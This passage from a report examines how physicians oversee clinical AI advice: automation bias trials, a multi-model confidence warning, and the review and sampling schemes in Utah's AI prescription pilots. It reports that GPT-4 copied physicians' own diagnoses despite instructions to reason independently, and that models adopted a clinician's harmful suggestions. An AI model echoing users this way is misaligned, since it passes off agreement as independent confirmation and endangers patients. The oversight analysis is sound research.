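Signal detection theory gives a rough idea of the cost. In its simplest form, every recommendation looks more or less strange to the reviewer, unsafe ones look stranger on average, and the reviewer stops anything beyond a personal threshold. Strangeness follows a normal curve for each kind of recommendation. The distance between the two averages, in standard deviations, is

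d′ = z(s) − z(f),

where z converts a proportion into a position on the normal curve. For these physicians, d′ is 0.95 + 0.55, or 1.5. If they raised their threshold until they stopped only 5% of safe recommendations, their sensitivity would fall to about 45%. More than half of the unsafe doses would then get through, and at a rate of 1% unsafe, 92% of the stops would still be false alarms.

This assumes that physicians' ability to tell safe from unsafe advice stays the same. It could improve with experience of the system or decline during long gaps between unsafe doses. A physician who reviewed ten recommendations a shift would see an unsafe one about every tenth shift.

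Some of the stops that count as false alarms may also have been reasonable. Doctors disagree about the right doses in sepsis, and the 19 eye-tracked physicians' first fluid doses differed from the group's mean by an average of 217 ml an hour. Stopping safe advice returns the patient to the dose the doctor would have given without the AI, so it harms the patient only if the AI's dose was better. But a hospital would install the system only if it hoped the AI's doses would often be better.

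### Weak advice in complex cases

Most of a working system's errors would probably be less obvious than the invented ones. In *Indirect Influences of Artificial Intelligence Advice on Complex Sepsis Treatment Decisions*, Sivaraman, Levin and colleagues (2026) studied a real model's advice, which was good on average but often poor in complex cases.

For each patient, the model finds the 100 most similar past cases and groups them by the treatment they received over four hours. The 12 possible treatments combine four choices about fluid (none, up to a litre, more than a litre, or diuretics to remove it) with three about vasopressors (none, one or several). The model recommends the treatment whose group had the lowest death rate.

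The researchers used weighted importance sampling, the method behind the AI Clinician's disputed score, to compare the model's recommendations with what doctors had done for 6,928 patients. The estimated value of the model's policy was 2.97 points higher than that of the doctors' decisions (95% interval 1.22 to 4.61). Survival was worth 30 points more than death, so this would mean roughly ten more survivors per 100 patients, which is a lot to expect from changing fluids and vasopressors. The model also shares the AI Clinician's problem with confounding. Its example recommendation is to stop fluids and wean the patient off all vasopressors, which doctors mostly do for patients already recovering.

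The researchers then repeated the comparison for four kinds of complex case:

| Kind of case | Share of patients | Model's estimated advantage over doctors (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|
| Plausible treatments differ widely | 39.9% | −1.43 (−4.21 to 1.83) |
| Abnormal results in at least five body systems | 21.1% | −2.98 (−6.24 to 1.38) |
| At least four plausible treatments | 15.9% | −1.70 (−4.97 to 3.72) |
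| Severe organ failure | 26.3% | +2.37 (−1.28 to 5.37) |

The model's advantage disappeared in the first three groups, although the intervals are too wide to show that it was worse than the doctors. The drop compared with other patients was statistically significant for cases with widely differing treatments and for cases with many abnormal results. The model kept most of its advantage for patients with severe organ failure, so its difficulty seems to come more from ambiguous cases than from very sick patients.

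### Physicians choose treatments for six complex patients

Sivaraman and colleagues next recruited critical-care physicians, 228 of whom completed an online experiment. The experiment used six vignettes based on real patients, chosen for their complexity. Five experienced specialists had rated every possible treatment from 1 (most likely to harm the patient) to 7 (most likely to help) without seeing the model's output. A choice counted as optimal if no other treatment for that patient had a higher rating.

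Each physician treated four to six patients and received advice for all but one of them. The researchers randomly assigned each physician one form of advice: a single recommended treatment, two or three options to consider, or one to three options to avoid.

| Advice | Optimal choices | Optimal choices if physicians had always followed it |
|---|---|---|
| None | 47.1% | – |
| One recommended treatment | 56.3% | 31.8% |
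| Options to consider | 47.9% | 31.2% |
| Options to avoid | 42.9% | 43.2% |

The 31.8% implies that the single recommendation was among the best treatments for only about two of the six patients. Physicians who saw it chose optimally 56.3% of the time, far more often than if they had always followed it. But physicians without advice also did better than that, choosing optimally 47.1% of the time. Comparing 56.3% with 47.1% is more useful, and that difference was not statistically significant (p = 0.077).

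The researchers had planned to analyse the seven-point ratings but switched to optimal choices because these are easier to interpret. On the ratings, the single recommendation's advantage over no advice was smaller and again not significant. The experiment is therefore good evidence that weak advice in this form did no serious harm on these six cases, but only slight evidence that it helped.

### Moving to a nearby treatment

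To find out how physicians had avoided the harm, the researchers placed the treatments on a grid, with fluids along one side and vasopressors along the other. A treatment was adjacent to the recommended one if it matched on one drug and was one step away on the other.

Without advice, physicians' treatment choices matched the model's recommendation 8.0% of the time. When they saw the recommendation, their choices matched it 26.8% of the time. The increase did not differ significantly between good and poor advice.

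Physicians' use of adjacent treatments did differ with the quality of the advice. The share who chose one fell from 48.7% to 21.3% when the advice was good and rose from 25.5% to 38.8% when it was poor, although the rise was not significant by itself. When the advice was poor, adjacent treatments were much more likely to be optimal than more distant ones, so choosing a treatment close to a bad recommendation often led to a good decision.

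One patient was a 63-year-old woman with sepsis from a kidney infection. Her blood pressure was 71/53 even after a litre of fluid, and faint crackles in her lungs suggested that more fluid might be risky. Physicians who saw the model's recommendation were 24 percentage points more likely than those without advice to make a vasopressor conditional on her response to fluid. The model could not have recommended this, because none of its 12 treatments was conditional.

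Sivaraman and colleagues call this advice adaptation. In the 2026 experiment, physicians often kept the recommended fluid plan and changed the vasopressor. *Ignore, Trust, or Negotiate* (Sivaraman, Bukowski and colleagues, 2023) had found similar behavior among 24 intensive-care clinicians who thought aloud while using the AI Clinician. Some ignored the advice and some relied on it, but many negotiated with it, following one part of a recommendation and adjusting or delaying another.

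The researchers think an unexpected recommendation made physicians reassess the patient. Physicians who saw a single recommendation were more likely than the other groups to say it made them second-guess their plan. One wrote, "I felt like someone else was watching over me judging my decision."

However, simple anchoring could produce much of the same pattern. Suppose every physician moves one step from their own plan towards the recommendation, regardless of its quality. When the advice was good, nearly half of unaided choices were already adjacent to it, so one step would take those physicians to the recommended treatment and leave fewer adjacent choices. When the advice was poor, most unaided choices were further away, so one step would bring many of them next to it. But this would also make physicians adopt good advice more often than poor advice, which the study did not clearly find,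 so anchoring may not be the whole explanation. The researchers did not record what each physician would have chosen before seeing the advice, and that information would help to settle the question.

Anchoring helps only if the best treatment is near the recommended one on the grid, and otherwise it can lead physicians away from the best treatment. For example, when a treatment that the specialists had rated highly appeared among the model's options to avoid, the share of physicians who chose it fell from 15.5% to 4.1%.

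### Extreme and moderate errors

The percentages from the simulated ward and the 2026 experiment are not directly comparable because the physicians had different tasks. In the ward, they said whether a dose was dangerous enough to stop. In the 2026 experiment, they had to find the best of 14 to 16 treatments, a question on which even specialists disagreed. The five panel members' ratings were so far apart for 28 of the 88 treatments that they had to discuss them.

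That difference probably explains most of the gap in how well physicians dealt with bad advice. An extreme dose conflicts with what every intensive-care doctor knows, so it is easy to recognise as wrong. Festor and colleagues acknowledge that, by choosing extreme doses, they may have overestimated how often physicians would stop unsafe advice. Withholding fluid from a patient who needs half a litre is a smaller error that a sensible colleague might make. Physicians have no obvious reason to reject such advice, just as clinicians had little reason to doubt the biased diagnostic model when it reported pneumonia in an old patient.

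Software could also check every recommendation against the numerical limits in the developers' list of hazards, which could catch many of the errors that physicians catch best. Physicians would still be useful for spotting doses that are dangerous only because of something outside the program's data, such as a leaking heart valve mentioned in a handover note.

### Judging before seeing the advice

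The physicians in the simulated ward also had to choose their own doses before they saw the AI's. This procedure, called cognitive forcing, is meant to make people think through a case before advice can influence them. It could explain why these physicians caught so many unsafe doses, but the study had no comparison group that saw the AI's doses first.

In *Challenges for human oversight in detecting system malfunctions in AI-assisted medical diagnostics*, Schlicker, Tepohl and colleagues (2026) asked 30 physicians and 18 final-year medical students to classify 40 recorded heart sounds as normal or abnormal with help from an AI. Half saw the AI's answer before giving their own. The other half gave an answer first and could change it after seeing the AI's. The AI was right on nine of the first ten recordings, six of the next ten, five of the ten after that and none of the last ten.

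Judging first did not protect participants from the AI's errors. In the last block, those who judged first were right 52% of the time, compared with 65% for those who saw the AI's answer first. With 24 people in each group, the gap could be due to chance, but judging first is unlikely to have helped. The unaided answers of those who judged first did not get significantly worse over the experiment, and in the last three blocks they were more accurate than the final answers. Some participants had therefore recorded the right answer and then switched to the AI's wrong one.

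Participants' confidence in their own first answers also fell faster than their trust in the AI. The researchers had told them the AI was 96% accurate, which may have led them to blame themselves for disagreements. Afterwards, only 12.5% of participants mentioned that the AI had become less reliable, and 37.5% did when asked directly whether anything had changed.

The errors in the heart-sound task also differed in kind from those on the ward. "Normal" and "abnormal" are both plausible answers for any heart, so a wrong one never looks absurd. A physician who chose 0.10 a minute earlier can see at once that a recommendation of 0.50 is out of line, but a participant who was unsure about a murmur learned only that the AI disagreed.

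Studies of other tasks have also found little benefit in having physicians make their own judgment before seeing an AI's. In *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026), pathologists who had already made their own estimates still moved about halfway to an AI's figure on average. *Human-AI Co-reasoning for Clinical Diagnosis with Evidence-Integrated Language Agent* (2026) reports that physicians who diagnosed patients before consulting an AI did no better than those who worked with it from the start, although each group had only a few physicians.

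*From Tool to Teammate* (Everett, Bunning and colleagues, 2025) randomly assigned 70 physicians to use a customised version of GPT-4 either before or after assessing a case themselves. Those who used it first scored 85% and those who used it second scored 82%, a difference that was not significant. The first group did significantly better on the final diagnosis and next steps. The AI alone scored close to 90%, so the trial mostly tested whether physicians would accept good advice and provides little evidence about whether they would catch errors.

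The trial did reveal a different risk in having physicians judge first. Physicians in the second group pasted their own answers into the chat, and GPT-4 tended to copy them despite instructions to analyse the case independently. In a sample of cases, GPT-4 listed all three of the physician's diagnoses 48% of the time when it had seen them and 3% of the time when it had not. A physician could easily mistake this agreement for independent confirmation. A system that asks physicians for a first judgement should therefore hide that judgement from the model.

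The extreme doses therefore explain the ward results better than the order of the steps does. Recording a first judgement may still be worthwhile for later analysis. A hospital that stored the first, recommended and final doses could calculate how much the AI influenced dosing across hundreds of patients and check whether it was moving doses in the wrong direction for a particular group. In the heart-sound experiment, such a log would have shown that the participants' first answers and the AI's answers were diverging from block to block, even though few participants noticed that the AI was failing.

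## Physicians given chatbot advice with planted errors

The AI in the heart-sound experiment gave only a one-word answer, but a chatbot also gives reasons for its diagnosis, and those can be wrong too. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*, by Qazi and colleagues, reports a randomized trial of 44 physicians from several medical institutions in Pakistan. The trial ran from June 20 to August 15, 2025. All the physicians had completed a 20-hour course on language models, which included how to evaluate the models' output critically.

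Each physician had 75 minutes to diagnose six vignettes and could consult advice from ChatGPT-4o, conventional references or both. The researchers planted serious errors in the advice on three of the six vignettes for 22 physicians chosen at random. The other 22 got advice with no planted errors.

In *When you work with intelligent machines, who gets to name the diagnosis*, Bihorac (2026) describes one of the errors. A 55-year-old woman had trouble swallowing, drooping eyelids and weakness that got worse as the day went on. Her blood contained antibodies associated with myasthenia gravis, a treatable disorder in which nerve signals fail to reach the muscles properly. The chatbot's advice suggested amyotrophic lateral sclerosis (ALS), a fatal disease of the nerves that control movement, and cited an electromyogram, a test of the muscles' electrical activity, although the physicians had received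 no such result.

According to Lahore University of Management Sciences' *Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning*, the trial's registry entry, the researchers wanted subtle errors that trained doctors should still be able to identify. A careful reader could have caught the ALS error in two ways, because the antibodies pointed to another disease and the test was not in the vignette. Even someone who knew little neurology could have noticed the missing test by checking the advice against the vignette.

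### How much the errors cost

An earlier registration, Lahore University of Management Sciences' *Trust or Verify?* (2025), explains the scoring. For each case, the physician names three possible diagnoses, the findings for and against each, a leading diagnosis and up to three next steps. Each plausible diagnosis earns one point. Findings and next steps earn one point if partly correct and two if completely correct. The leading diagnosis earns one point if it is reasonable and two if it is the best answer. If graders score the findings separately for each diagnosis, the maximum is 23 points, of which the leading diagnosis accounts for only two. Three physicians graded the answers without knowing which group each came from.

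The physicians given error-free advice scored 84.9% on average, compared with 73.3% for those given flawed advice. The leading diagnosis was right 90.5% of the time in the first group and 76.1% in the second. After adjustment, the difference in diagnostic accuracy was 18.3 points (95% interval 10.0 to 26.6).

The average scores differ by 11.6 points, but the main result is a difference of 14.0 points (8.3 to 19.7 in the preprint) after adjusting for differences between the groups other than the advice. Case difficulty alone can't explain the increase, because both groups had the same six cases. The group with flawed advice probably had some other small advantage, such as more experienced members or fewer answers on the hardest cases. Random assignment can easily leave such an imbalance with only 22 people in each group.

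Both figures understate how much the planted errors lowered scores in the cases that contained them. If the two groups did equally well on the three cases without errors, the whole raw gap came from the other three, where the score would have fallen from about 85% to 62%. NEJM Clinician reports that only about 70% of participants in each group consulted ChatGPT, and the errors could have misled only those who read them. Among those participants, the loss would be about 33 points.

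The scores also varied more with flawed advice, with a standard deviation of 30.5 points compared with 19.7 without it, which suggests that the errors affected some answers much more than others. If the sound cases were unaffected, the standard deviation on the three flawed cases would be about 35 points. That would fit some physicians rejecting an error and doing well, and others accepting it and doing very badly.

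The 14-point gap combines the damage from bad advice with the loss of good advice. The trial had no unaided group, so it can't show the harm compared with having no chatbot. Jabbour and colleagues did measure unaided accuracy in their experiment on biased models, so their 11.3-point loss is a different quantity, despite its similar size. Bihorac adds that everyone in the Pakistani trial took the course, so nobody can tell how much it helped.

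### Automation bias or ordinary misinformation

Zwaan, Rodman and Shimizu replied that the effect resembles the known harm of any inaccurate information and may not be specific to automation. The trial can't show whether they are right, because both groups received advice from the same chatbot and only its correctness differed.

To decide between the two readings, researchers could show the same wrong advice about ALS to two groups, telling one that it came from ChatGPT and the other that it came from a colleague. If both groups did equally badly, the reply would be right. If the ChatGPT group did worse, the difference would be automation bias. Researchers could measure the total harm by comparing both groups with a third that received no advice. They would also have to tell the second group that the colleague had read only the vignette, because a real colleague who mentions an electromyogram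 has quite possibly seen one, and believing them would be sensible.

Gaube, Suresh and colleagues (2021), in *Do as AI say*, ran an experiment of this kind with chest X-rays. In it, 138 radiologists and 127 physicians trained in internal or emergency medicine each diagnosed eight patients, with accurate advice on six and inaccurate advice on two. Human experts wrote all the advice, but the researchers told some participants it came from an AI and others it came from an experienced radiologist.

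Inaccurate advice made both the radiologists and the other physicians much less accurate, and its stated source made no significant difference (p = 0.18 for the radiologists and 0.08 for the others). The second p-value is low enough that a modest difference could still exist. The radiologists rated the advice as lower in quality when it was labeled as AI, but they were no better at resisting it.

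Each radiologist saw only two patients with wrong advice, which is too few to tell whether some reviewers reliably catch errors while others never do. Of the radiologists, 28.3% diagnosed both patients correctly and 27.5% got both wrong. Gaube and colleagues call the second group susceptible. But the radiologists were right about half the time on these patients, and if each had a 50% chance of being right on each patient, about 25% would have got both right and about 25% both wrong.

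Other evidence on whether the stated source of advice matters is mixed. *Non-task expert physicians benefit from correct explainable AI advice when reviewing X-rays* used the same materials but only correct advice, and physicians were more accurate when the advice was labelled as coming from AI. *Doctors Trust AI Consultation Advice as Much as Human Advice, Study Finds* (2026) describes a randomized study in which internal medicine faculty adopted recommendations at nearly identical rates whether they believed an AI or a human had written them. *Source-Dependent Deference in Medical Imaging Agents Under Falsified Findings* (2026) calls the question unsettled and cites a finding by Madhavan and Wiegmann that people penalise machine experts more heavily than human experts for the same error rate.

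On balance, the reply looks right about the label, but these experiments don't show whether a chatbot's text is more persuasive than a colleague's for other reasons, such as its fluency or invented details. A doctor can also consult a chatbot about every patient, which few colleagues would accept, so even an ordinary tendency to accept wrong information could do more harm.

General warnings about machines might help if the AI label were the problem, but if doctors give too much weight to any wrong diagnosis they read, it would be more useful to tell them which piece of advice to doubt.

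### A traffic light for each case

Qazi's group tested a warning of that kind in a 2026 follow-up with 72 physicians and ChatGPT-5.1. Lahore University of Management Sciences' *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*, the registry entry, describes the design and lists a planned enrollment of 50 physicians. As before, the advice contained planted errors for three of the six vignettes. This time both groups received the same advice, but only one saw the warning.

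The warning had two parts. At the top of the advice panel, physicians saw ChatGPT's accuracy on standard medical datasets, which was meant to remind them that it makes mistakes. Beneath it, a coloured signal accompanied the advice for each case. Three models, Claude Sonnet 4.5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-5.1 itself, each rated their confidence in the recommendation. If c is the average of the three ratings and a is ChatGPT's accuracy on the datasets, the signal was

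- red if c was below a;
- orange if c was at least a but below 100%;
- green if c was 100%.

This system shows doubtful advice instead of withholding it, and it directs the physician's suspicion to particular cases, which a general accuracy figure can't do.

The thresholds have some odd effects. If ChatGPT's accuracy were 90% (an invented figure), one low rating could turn the signal red, since ratings of 100, 100 and 65 average 88. Three ratings of 95 would turn it orange. The signal turns green only if all three models are completely certain. The threshold for red also rises with accuracy on the datasets, so a better model would trigger more red signals unless the ratings rose too. Comparing the average rating with accuracy makes sense only if a model that reports 90% confidence is right about 90% of the time.

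A warning that merely made physicians more suspicious could raise their scores on the three cases with faulty advice and lower them on the three with sound advice, so the two effects have to be weighed against each other. If it added 10 points on the flawed cases and took away 3 on the sound ones, the average over the six vignettes would rise by 3.5 points. But if only 5% of a real system's advice was faulty, the same warning would lower the average by more than two points. The registered plan included comparing the effect across the colours, which is closer to what a hospital needs to know than a single average.

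### When the rating models share the error

The signal can identify a wrong diagnosis only if at least one rating model flags it as doubtful. Suppose each of the three models misses 30% of wrong recommendations. If their misses are independent, all three will miss the same one only 2.7% of the time. But suppose every model misses the same 20% of wrong recommendations, and each independently misses one in eight of the rest. Each model still misses 30% overall, but all three now miss the same one about 20% of the time, and adding a fourth or fifth model would barely help.

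Planted errors probably make the warning seem more effective than it would be in practice. A second model can easily detect that an electromyogram is missing from the vignette. The mistakes ChatGPT makes unprompted may come from an unusual presentation or a gap in the medical literature, and other models trained on much the same literature are more likely to repeat them. Including GPT-5.1 among the raters makes this worse, because it is checking for its own kind of mistake. A fairer test would use errors that ChatGPT had made unprompted.

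The raters may also be swayed by the recommendation they are rating. Lopez, Everett and colleagues (2026), in *Clinician input steers AI toward accurate and harmful recommendations*, gave models 61 difficult published cases, along with the reasoning of an imaginary clinician who had not considered the right diagnosis. Of the 21 configurations of eight models tested, 14 became significantly less likely to include the right diagnosis in their own lists. The average drop was 5.4 points, but GPT-4o's was 29.8. Claude Sonnet 4.5, one of the raters in the follow-up trial, lost 1.6 to 4.9 points depending on its settings, so the effect on the signal might be small. Designers could avoid most of this effect by having each rater diagnose the patient before it sees the recommendation.

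Asking a model the same question repeatedly removes some mistakes but not all. Lopez and colleagues ran each case 20 times and counted only the harmful suggestions that a model copied from the clinician in more than half of the runs. The share of potentially fatal suggestions that models repeated fell from 32.1% to 5.3%, and the share of mildly harmful ones fell from 58.4% to 21.8%. Averaging several ratings would also miss the consistent errors that remained.

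When every rater shares an error, the physician sees a wrong diagnosis with a reassuring traffic-light colour. Citations gave the same kind of false reassurance in *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance*. Physicians had some reason to trust the citations, because the model was right on 92.9% of questions for which most of the physicians judging it thought a citation supported the answer, and on 65.8% of the others. Physicians could be just as persuaded by a wrong traffic light if the light is nearly always right.

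### How often physicians correct a language model

The citation study is also one of the better examples of review that helped. After seeing the model's answers, the 46 physicians corrected 110 of their errors but abandoned 23 correct answers. When they had been right and the model was wrong, they kept their answer 64.6% of the time.

The published counts also show how well the physicians reviewed the model's answers. Over the 736 decisions, the model was right 644 times (87.5%), while the physicians' final answers were right 608 times (82.6%). The physicians answered correctly on 31 of the 92 questions the model got wrong, but incorrectly on 67 that it got right. They did much better with the model than without it, but always accepting its answer would have been more accurate still. A hospital that wants physicians to catch the model's errors would also need a way to keep them from rejecting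 its correct answers.

In *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy*, Spitzer, Hendriks and colleagues (2026) tested whether the form of the advice matters. They asked 101 American radiologists to diagnose 20 patients from scans and short case descriptions. One group worked alone, and the others saw GPT-4's output as a single diagnosis, a ranked list of five, or a diagnosis with step-by-step reasoning. The diagnosis with step-by-step reasoning raised accuracy by 12.2 points over working alone (95% interval 5.3 to 19.2). The other two formats made no significant difference.

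Spitzer and colleagues conclude that step-by-step reasoning helped radiologists identify and correct the model's errors, but their figures on wrong diagnoses offer little support for this. Radiologists gave the same wrong diagnosis as the model 30.4% of the time with step-by-step reasoning, and 25.0% or 30.6% with a single diagnosis, depending on whether its brief explanation was correct. The rates were highest with the ranked list, at 63.3% and 80.0%, counting only its top entry.

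GPT-4 was also right more often when it reasoned step by step (80% of cases, against 75% when it gave a single diagnosis and 65% for the top diagnosis on its list). The step-by-step format still had an advantage in a statistical model that adjusted for this difference. But the advantage was no longer significant when the researchers kept only cases where all three formats were right or all three were wrong. More accurate advice could therefore explain much of the gain. Each format was wrong in only four to seven cases, and these were not always the same cases across formats.

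A radiologist who gives the same wrong diagnosis as a model may have followed the model or made the same mistake independently. Cusacovich, Pinilla and Garcia Castro (2026) separated these possibilities in *Real-Time Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic Copilot in Simulated Primary Care Consultations*. Thirteen Spanish family physicians held 260 spoken consultations with simulated patients, using 40 deliberately difficult cases. An AI assistant listened to every consultation but hid its suggestions in a randomly chosen subset.

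When physicians could see the suggestions, they included the right diagnosis among their three answers 74.6% of the time, compared with 62.3% when they couldn't. When the assistant's main suggestion was wrong, the physician's first diagnosis matched it 55.8% of the time if it was visible and 38.8% if it was hidden, so more than two-thirds of the apparent deference would have happened anyway. The visible suggestion may have added the remaining 17 percentage points, but the study was too small to rule out chance (p = 0.09).

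Even the hidden suggestions depended partly on the physicians, because the assistant's only information about the case came from the conversation. A physician who failed to ask about a crucial symptom could mislead both the assistant and themselves. Reviewers in this position can't use the missing information to correct the model, because they don't have it either. The company that makes the assistant also took part in the study.

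The most encouraging result is that wrong advice swayed experienced physicians less than laypeople in Xu and colleagues' experiments on skin conditions. Columbia DBMI's *The Persuasively Misinformed Patient* reports that, among the nearly 800 participants, explanations raised laypeople's accuracy by about 13% when the AI was right and lowered it by about 21% when it was wrong. The physicians' accuracy held steady even with bad advice. Medical students deferred to wrong advice more than experienced doctors did, which suggests that practice matters as well as textbook knowledge.

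In that study, physicians deferred more to the AI if they saw its suggestion before making their own judgement. Judging first did not reduce deference in the heart-sound experiment, perhaps because its participants had less to check the AI's answer against. An experienced doctor looking at a rash, by contrast, can compare the AI's explanation with what is visible on the skin.

Diagnoses of rare diseases are harder to check, even for trained doctors. In *Performance of Large Language Models in Diagnosing Rare Hematologic Diseases*, physicians who saw a biased response from a language model often kept their first answer or changed it for a worse one. Showing them the model's reasoning didn't reduce the effect. They tended to rate these responses as neutral or poor, which suggests that many sensed something was wrong but couldn't find the right diagnosis.

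## Physician review of AI prescriptions in Utah and the laws that call for human review

In Utah, physicians now review an AI's prescriptions for patients who will take the drugs, whereas the physicians in these experiments judged advice about invented or past patients. The state's Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy and a profession's regulator can together relax particular state rules for one company, at first for up to 12 months, to gather evidence on whether the rules should change. Doctronic, a telehealth company, began using its AI to renew existing prescriptions under such an arrangement in January 2026. Nolla Health's AI began issuing new prescriptions for acne on October 5, 2026. In both pilots, physicians check everything at first and less later.

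### How the AI renews a prescription

Doctronic's pilot covers 192 drugs for chronic conditions, according to *Utah's Experiment With AI-Driven Prescription Renewals* (2026), a commentary by the Stanford law professor Michelle Mello. Utah's *Draft Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, Doctronic, LLC* (2026) describes the procedure. Patients prove their identity and photograph the pill bottle or its label. The AI compares the prescription with the records of Surescripts, a prescription data service, then asks about side effects, other drugs, allergies, recent illnesses and any laboratory tests the drug requires. If a renewal fits the clinical guidelines, the AI sends it to the pharmacy. It passes complicated or contradictory cases to a physician. It can't start a new drug, change a treatment plan or renew a controlled substance.

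Physicians were to review the first 250 patients' renewals before the pharmacy received them and the next 1,000 patients' renewals afterwards. After that, they would check 5% to 10% of renewals each month. They judge whether the renewal was appropriate, whether the AI took an accurate history, and whether it screened properly for drug interactions.

The state later tightened the first phase. According to the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Frequently Asked Questions*, each group of medications now needs 250 filled prescriptions of its own before it can move to the second phase, and the office must approve the move. The state also took the sedative butalbital and the heart-rhythm drug flecainide off the list.

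### What the first months showed

In May 2026, the state published results for the first five months of the pilot. TechTarget reports that the AI recommended renewal in 72% of cases and escalated the other 28% to a physician. Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic’s AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah* reports that reviewing physicians agreed with 91% of the recommended renewals, but cautions that the sample was small and that the data came from Doctronic's own physicians. The state has started an independent review.

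Out of every 100 requests, the AI would have renewed six or seven that a physician would not have, at least not as proposed. How alarming that is depends on what the disagreements were about. *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement*, an update from the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy about three months into the pilot, reports that Doctronic scored the disagreements on a published scale of medical risk and rated none above "minor-to-moderate". Nobody had reported a serious safety incident. Outside testers who tried to misuse the system had found potential weaknesses, though the office thought its guardrails made harm to ordinary users unlikely. The office did not yet have robust evidence of benefits.

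A 91% agreement rate is also hard to interpret without knowing how often two physicians would agree about the same renewals. If they would also agree about 91% of the time, the AI might be no worse than a second physician, but if they would agree 99% of the time, most of the AI's disagreements with physicians would probably be its mistakes.

The Utah Department of Commerce set much stricter requirements for another refill pilot, run by Legion Health. Legion's AI must reach more than 98% agreement on its first 250 requests and more than 99% on the next 1,000, which allows at most four disagreements in the first stage and nine in the second. Doctronic's agreement lists physician agreement among its benchmarks but sets no minimum rate, and 91% would be well below Legion's first-stage minimum.

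### The medical board asks for a suspension

Eleven of the 14 members of the Utah Medical Licensing Board (2026) signed an April 20 letter asking the state to suspend Doctronic's pilot. They objected that they had heard of the agreement only after the system was live. They also disputed that refills are routine, because each one is a chance to adjust the dose, look for side effects and check whether the drug still works. Without that reassessment, patients could stay on outdated or second-best treatment for months or years.

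The state refused the next day. In its *DOPL and OAIP Response to Board Concerns* (2026), the Utah Department of Commerce argued that the pilot was already operating safely at the standard of care because a physician still reviewed every refill. It said later phases would begin only after the earlier ones had been consistently safe, and invited the board to examine the agreement rates.

That answers the worry about April 2026 reasonably well, provided the physicians were catching the errors, but not the worry about the later phases, which were the point of the pilot. Public Citizen's *Letter to Utah Office of AI Policy* (2026) criticizes the staged design on this point because it replaces continuous human review with episodic review. The board has since set up a working group on AI that discusses new proposals with the office.

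### New prescriptions for acne

Nolla's AI makes a diagnosis and starts treatment, which Doctronic's is not allowed to do. According to KSL's *Utah pilot lets artificial intelligence prescribe acne treatments*, patients pay a $4.99 subscription, answer health questions and upload photographs of their faces. The AI can choose only from preapproved creams and other topical treatments. It must turn away or escalate patients who are under 18, pregnant or breastfeeding, or who have severe acne. Nolla says clinicians agreed with more than 96% of the AI's recommendations in real cases before the launch.

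Accounts of the review stages differ. ASCO AI in Oncology's *Utah Pilot Tests AI-Issued Initial Prescriptions* (2026) describes Nolla's own plan, while the state's questions-and-answers page gives the rules for Nolla's type of pilot.

| Stage | Doctronic, original agreement | Nolla, as ASCO AI in Oncology reports it | State rules for pilots like Nolla's |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before issue | First 250 patients | First 100 patients, one physician | Every prescription, two physicians |
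| After issue | Next 1,000 patients | 500 patients, reviewed daily | Weekly reviews |
| Sampling | 5–10% each month | A sample each week | At least 10% each month |

The state's rules require a pilot to reach at least 95% agreement between physicians and AI before it leaves the first stage. The pilot must also have missed no "hard stops", conditions such as pregnancy that should block a prescription.

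The rules for pilots like Nolla's also require the company to report a critical system failure, a data breach or a severe adverse event to the state within 24 hours. The AI then stops prescribing on its own, and physicians go back to reviewing everything. Doctronic's original agreement doesn't automatically restore physician review after such an event, but the state can demand a plan to fix problems and can end the pilot at any time for any reason.

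An automatic trigger is an improvement, though it depends on somebody noticing the event and connecting it with the prescription. It suits a severe allergic reaction but would probably miss a rash that the AI mistook for acne and that didn't get better, unless a weekly check-in or a dissatisfied patient brought the case to a clinician.

### What the first hundred patients can reveal

The sampling formula from the start of the report gives a rough idea of what reviewers can find at each stage. Nobody has published the reviewers' sensitivity in these pilots, so the figures below are illustrations based on the assumption that a physician notices 80% of the faults in the cases they review.

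| Patients reviewed | Chance of exposing a fault in 2% of cases | Chance of exposing a fault in 0.2% of cases |
|---|---|---|
| 100 (Nolla, before issue) | 80% | 15% |
| 250 (Doctronic, before issue) | 98% | 33% |
| 500 (Nolla, after issue) | Over 99% | 55% |
| 1,250 (Doctronic, both stages) | Over 99% | 86% |

Checking the first hundred patients is likely to catch common faults but will probably miss rare ones. A fault in 0.2% of cases would affect 200 people in 100,000, which may be tolerable for a slightly weak acne cream but not for the wrong dose of a heart drug.

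If two physicians each independently notice 80% of faults, together they notice 96%, but adding the second physician raises the chance of exposing the rarer fault in 100 patients only from 15% to 17%. Having one physician review another 100 patients instead would raise it to 27%. A second physician can still help a patient whose faulty prescription the first one missed.

The state's change to Doctronic's first phase does much more. Suppose that blood thinners make up 5% of renewals and that the AI wrongly renews 2% of them. Those errors would account for one in every 1,000 renewals overall. Reviewing 250 renewals of all kinds would have an 18% chance of exposing the problem, compared with 98% for reviewing 250 renewals of blood thinners alone.

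Physician review can expose a fault without stopping it. Under a 95% agreement rule, an AI can pass with five disagreements in every 100 cases, and a fault in 2% of cases would usually produce only one or two. Someone has to read the disagreements and check whether they have a common cause. Doctronic's pilot requires further analysis of each disagreement, which matters more for stopping such faults than the overall agreement rate.

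The agreement rate also rises when reviewers stop paying attention. A physician who approved every prescription without reading it would give the AI a perfect agreement rate and advance it to the next stage. In the experiments with planted errors, even trained physicians accepted some bad advice, so a high agreement rate could reflect a good AI, inattentive reviewers or both.

The state could estimate what share of faulty prescriptions reviewers catch by adding invented patients, whose prescriptions have known faults, to the review queue. Airports do something similar when they project images of fake weapons into the X-rays of passengers' bags. The state could then consider this estimate alongside the agreement rate. Some of the invented patients would need to have sound prescriptions, so that reviewers couldn't do well just by rejecting more.

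### From reviewing everyone to reviewing a sample

Once physicians review only a sample, more patients receive faulty prescriptions before a reviewer finds the fault. For the fault that affects 0.2% of cases, a physician with 80% sensitivity has to review about 1,870 cases for a 95% chance of finding it. If physicians review every case, about four patients receive a faulty prescription in that time. With a 10% sample, the AI will have issued about 18,700 prescriptions by then, about 37 of them faulty. With the 5% sample that Doctronic's agreement allows, about 75 will be faulty.

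Physician review can still protect some patients after a prescription is issued. If a physician reviews an acne prescription the next day, the patient may not have started using the medication. A monthly review of a blood pressure prescription leaves more time for harm, though the patient was already taking the drug.

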